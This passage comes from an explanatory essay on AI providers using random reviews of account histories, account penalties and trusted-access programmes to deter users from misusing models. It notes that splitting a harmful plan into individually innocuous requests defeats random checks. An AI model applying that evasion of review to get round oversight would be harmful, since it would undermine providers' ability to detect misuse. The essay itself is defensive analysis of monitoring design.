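Random checks catch nothing if no part is recognisable on its own. For example, two lookups can together reveal a newcomer's salary, but an auditor who reads only one of them sees an ordinary question about an average. r is then zero for each part, so the 0.95 in the formula becomes 1 and every part goes undetected, however many there are.

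The provider has to pick a person or an account at random and read its whole history. If that history is complete and reviewers recognise 80% of harmful histories, reviewing slightly more than one account in eight would bring q·r above 10%, as in the expense example.

Random checks are less likely to catch a plan that becomes recognisable only near its end. Suppose a plan has twenty parts, and a reviewer can recognise it only after seeing at least fifteen. If each new request has a 5% chance of triggering a perfect review of the history so far, only reviews at the last six requests can discover the plan. The chance of at least one such review is about 26%, compared with 64% if each part were recognisable on its own. A review before the fifteenth request may wrongly clear the account. To stop the harm as well as detect it, the provider also has to hold back the last answer until the review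 is finished.

### What a provider can take away

An AI provider's main penalty is closing an account. If a new one costs $50 and the user would gain $1,000 from misuse, the formula requires q·r to be above

1,000/(1,000 + 50) ≈ 95%.

That means an almost perfect check on nearly everything. Deterrence is even harder if the review comes after the answer, because the offender keeps the gain. The condition then becomes q·r > g/P. Here g/P is 20 and q·r can't be more than 1, so no amount of checking would deter this user.

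Trusted access can raise the penalty, because it gives a user who seems honest something to lose, which an anonymous account doesn't. A security consultant who depends on it for work might lose $50,000 of income if the provider withdrew it. For the same $1,000 gain, q·r then needs to be only about 2%, whether or not the consultant keeps the gain. Both companies tie access to an identity or an organisation, so replacing it takes more than a new email address. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, and treats serving customers through the programme without approval as grounds for removal.

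Random checks deter misuse only if the penalty falls on the person who misuses the account. A thief loses almost nothing when the provider closes someone else's account, so P is close to zero and the checks can't deter the thief. An employee who misuses a company's access may lose their job, but most of the provider's penalty falls on the employer, which gives the employer a reason to supervise staff and limit who has access.

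A large gain weakens deterrence just as a small penalty does. If a state-backed group expects to gain $1 million and would lose $50,000 in work if caught, q·r would again have to be above 95% to deter it. Random review therefore works best on people with modest gains in prospect and a reputation to protect. Against well-funded attackers, the provider has to block the harmful answer or action itself.

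Random review can still measure misuse that it fails to deter, including misuse that a monitor never flags. If a provider reviewed the full histories of 3,000 randomly chosen trusted accounts and found no misuse, it could be 95% confident that at most about one trusted account in 1,000 was misusing its access in a way the reviewers could recognise. If the reviewers could recognise only half of all misuse, the limit for all misuse would be about one account in 500.
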